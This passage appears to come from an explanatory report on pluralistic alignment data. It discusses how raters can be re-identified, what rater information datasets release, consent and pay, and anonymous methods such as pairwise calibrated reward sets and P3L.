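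Suppose someone knows that a colleague was a rater for this dataset, and that she is a White woman aged 55 to 64 with a bachelor's degree, a parent and a political independent, for whom religion is very important. If only one rater fits that description, that person can read all 20 of her ratings, including which insults she did not find toxic, and her answer about her sexual orientation. Fleisig's team found that most combinations of traits and survey answers in this dataset belong to a single rater. The risk to the colleague is somewhat lower than this suggests, because few people would know both her traits and her survey answers.

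Text that people write themselves is more revealing. In December 2025 the AI company Anthropic published 1,250 interviews in which professionals talked to an AI interviewer about their use of AI. Li (2026), in *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, gave interviews with scientists to widely available language models that can search the web. The models linked six of 24 interviews to specific scientific works and their authors, and in some cases identified the interviewee. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* reports that an agent repeated the result in minutes per person, while a human investigator would need hours.

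Scientists who describe their own published research are unusually easy to identify, so these results don't carry over to ratings on a five-point scale. They are more relevant to PRISM, whose participants filled in a profile and wrote their own prompts, often about their values. Anyone planning a similar dataset should assume that software can search every conversation for clues to the participant's identity.

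Rater vectors can contain some information about demographic traits even when they are trained without demographic data. *You Are What You Annotate* (2023) trained its vectors this way and presents the method as a protection for raters' privacy, but when it grouped similar vectors, the groups differed in their demographic make-up. A published vector could therefore give an outsider some evidence of a trait that the rater never disclosed, although the evidence is probably weak for most traits.

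### How much to release

Prabhakaran and colleagues distinguish four levels of information a dataset can include. The level determines which of the models described in earlier sections a developer can build.

| What the dataset includes | What a developer can build from it |
|---|---|
| One label for each text | a classifier that predicts the majority answer |
| The share of raters who gave each label | a model of the spread of answers |
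| Each rater's labels, under an anonymous code | rater vectors, personal reward models, groups discovered from answers |
| Each rater's labels and traits | juries with seats for declared groups |

They recommend that dataset developers release each rater's labels, preferably anonymously, and let users of the data decide how to combine them. They also recommend that developers include raters' traits "when viable to do so responsibly" and document how they recruited raters and assigned work to them. The condition on including traits matters most, and the paper does not define it.

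*A View From Somewhere* (2023), a dataset of judgments about which faces look alike, is an example of the fullest release of rater data. It publishes each rater's age, nationality, ancestry and gender identity with their consent, and replaces their Amazon Mechanical Turk account numbers with random ones. The random numbers prevent anyone from looking up the account, but someone could still identify a rater from a rare combination of traits.

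Developers have several ways to reduce the risk:

- They can ask less invasive questions. In Fleisig's test, survey answers about life online predicted ratings as well as demographic traits did, so a developer who doesn't need seats for declared groups could collect the survey answers alone. This has a cost, because the model given both was more accurate than the model given either one.
- They can recruit more raters, so that fewer people stand out. Orlikowski and colleagues suggest this, but point out that it protects privacy only if the system also combines the individual predictions before anyone sees them.
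- They can use differential privacy, which adds random noise during training so that the finished model would be almost the same without any one person's data. Gordon's team recommend exploring it. It suits the parts of a model that all raters share better than it suits a rater vector, which is useful only because it depends on one person's answers.

### What raters agree to

Anthropic told Northeastern Global News (2026) that its interviewees had agreed to take part knowing their answers would be public, and that the dataset did not attribute any answer to a named person. But a person can agree to publish an anonymous interview without agreeing to let strangers identify them. Gordon and colleagues think developers should warn raters that others may be able to infer their private traits.

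A person who agrees to rate 20 comments for a virtual jury also gives the developer a model whose predictions can replace that person's votes for as long as it runs. An honest consent form would explain this and how to withdraw. Deleting a rater's vector removes them from all future juries, but their answers will still affect the shared layers unless the developer retrains the model without those answers.

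Raters are also in a weak position to refuse. Díaz and colleagues report a median wage of roughly $2 an hour for crowd workers. In one survey, 94% of workers had done work that the client rejected or did not pay for. Some platforms give clients full rights to the answers even when they reject the work or don't pay for it, so a worker's unpaid ratings could be used to put them on a virtual jury. Díaz's team propose questions for developers to answer in writing at each stage, from designing the task and selecting raters to releasing and maintaining the data. The answers would make poor terms visible but would not improve them on their own.

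### Matching the split without identities

A developer can avoid many of these problems by not recording who gave each answer. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues, NeurIPS 2025) shows how to represent a divided panel using only the share of raters who preferred each response. The method trains several reward functions and gives them weights that add up to 1. The set is pairwise calibrated if, for every pair of responses, the total weight of the functions that prefer the first response equals the share of people who prefer it.

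Suppose a prompt has three responses, A, B and C. In each pair, 60% of raters prefer the response that comes earlier in the alphabet. A single reward function that scores A above B and B above C predicts 100% for all three pairs, so it misses each share by 40 points. A Bradley-Terry model can predict shares in between, but it can't match all three either, because its score gaps add up. Two reward functions can:

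| Reward function | Weight | A over B | B over C | A over C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ranks A, B, C | 0.6 | yes | yes | yes |
| Ranks C, B, A | 0.4 | no | no | no |
| Share that the set predicts | | 60% | 60% | 60% |

For real data, the measure of calibration is the average squared difference between the predicted and actual shares. Halpern and colleagues prove that k reward functions are enough to keep this error at or below 1/(4k). Their proof draws k people at random and gives each person's reward function equal weight, as in a random jury. With 12 jurors the error is at most 0.021, a typical miss of 14 percentage points or less. The proof assumes that the developer already knows each juror's reward function. Finding a perfectly calibrated set from the shares alone is NP-hard even for a single prompt, so no known method can do it quickly in every case.

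In practice they build an approximate set of reward functions step by step. They train the first function on the vote shares, then train the next on the difference between the real shares and the first one's predictions. Then they adjust all the weights and repeat. In the example, the first function would rank A, B, C and overestimate every share by 40 points. Those errors would push the second towards the opposite ranking, and the best weights would be 0.6 and 0.4.

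The team tried this with up to eight reward models on four datasets, three with human raters and one with simulated ones. Sets of two to four models had a lower error than any single model that always picks one winner could achieve, and the improvement levelled off at around six models. This comparison somewhat overstates the method's advantage, because an ordinary Bradley-Terry model also predicts shares and should have a lower error than a model that always predicts 0% or 100%.

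The method also needs several people to judge the same pair. PRISM has only one rater for each conversation, so it can't be used this way. Even with four raters, the recorded share can only be 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100%. Halpern and colleagues prove that the noise from having so few raters adds the same amount to the expected error of every set, so a developer with enough pairs can still find the best set.

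### Different panels, same shares

The reward functions in a calibrated set need not resemble any real rater, because different panels can produce the same shares. In the example, 60% of the raters may rank A, B, C and the other 40% C, B, A. The shares would be identical if 20% ranked A, B, C, 40% ranked A, C, B, and 40% ranked B, C, A. A is the favourite of 60% of the raters on both panels, but the other 40% favour C on the first panel and B on the second.

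A developer who has only the shares can't tell which panel produced them. The set with weights of 0.6 and 0.4 is perfectly calibrated for both panels, but a chatbot that picked one of the set's functions at random, by weight, for each answer would give C 40% of the time, even to the second panel. Halpern's team acknowledge this limit. To learn how many people like each response best, the developer would have to ask raters for full rankings or for their favourite among several responses.

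They also prove that a developer can drop the functions that disagree most with the population without losing much calibration. The aim is to keep extreme views out of the set. But this filter counts only how often a function disagrees with the population, so it can't distinguish dangerous views from the ordinary tastes of a small minority.

### Preference directions in anonymous feedback

Preference-PCA Pluralistic Learning (P3L), a method from October 2026, also works with anonymous comparisons but aims to serve individual users. *Steerable Pluralistic Policy Alignment from Anonymized Crowd Feedback* presents it for simulated driving and robot tasks, where people compare two recordings of behaviour. An encoder turns each recording into a list of numbers, and for each comparison the method subtracts the rejected recording's numbers from the preferred one's. It then applies principal component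 analysis (PCA) to the differences from all comparisons to find the few directions along which they vary most. It keeps each direction and its opposite, since one user may want what another dislikes.

A new user then makes some comparisons, and each direction gets a weight based on how well it predicts their choices. Suppose one direction scores moving a kettle higher than opening a microwave. If each of the user's choices has probability 0.8 under this direction, it has probability 0.2 under the opposite direction, and these become the two weights. The user's reward for a recording is then 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 times its score along the first direction.

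The paper compares this with a version whose training data records which user made each comparison. The table shows the results for a simulated kitchen robot whose users each want a different task done.

| | Pooled model | P3L with identities | P3L without identities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choices predicted, 2 users | 50% | 100% | 90% |
| Choices predicted, 4 users | 55% | 78% | 72% |
| Robot completes the user's task, 2 users | 27% | 83% | 33% |
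| Robot completes the user's task, 4 users | 0% | 66% | 5% |

Without identities, P3L still predicts choices far better than the pooled model, but a robot trained on its rewards seldom does what the user wanted. Among the other environments, removing identities made no difference to how well P3L predicted choices for a robot arm that reaches for targets, but for a humanoid robot it made the predictions ten points worse and barely better than the pooled model's.

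Each simulated user cares about only one goal, so the main directions in the data are likely to match what users want. Real people mix several concerns, and one direction may blend the tastes of quite different people. The developer also has to decide how many directions to keep. Only the people who supplied the training data can stay anonymous, because each new user must answer 15 to 250 questions, depending on the task, and the developer must link those answers to that user.

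### Juries without names

Neither method lets a designer put a particular person or group on the jury. A designer who wants six Muslim jurors for posts about Islam can't find them in a calibrated set, because its reward functions don't correspond to particular people or groups. Halpern and colleagues suggest choosing the function whose outlook best matches a preference the user has declared, but someone first has to work out what outlook each function represents.

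A calibrated set also copies the make-up of its panel. If 74% of the raters are White, as on the toxicity set's implicit jury, the set reproduces the split among those raters, and the designer can't reweight it later. Whoever recruited the panel has then decided whose views count, which is the hidden choice that Gordon's team wanted to make explicit. A developer can reduce this problem by recruiting a balanced panel before discarding the identities. Storing separate vote shares for each group would let designers assign jury seats by group again without keeping any individual's record, but it would require several raters from every group on every pair. With five raters per item, as in the toxicity set, most groups would have one vote or none.
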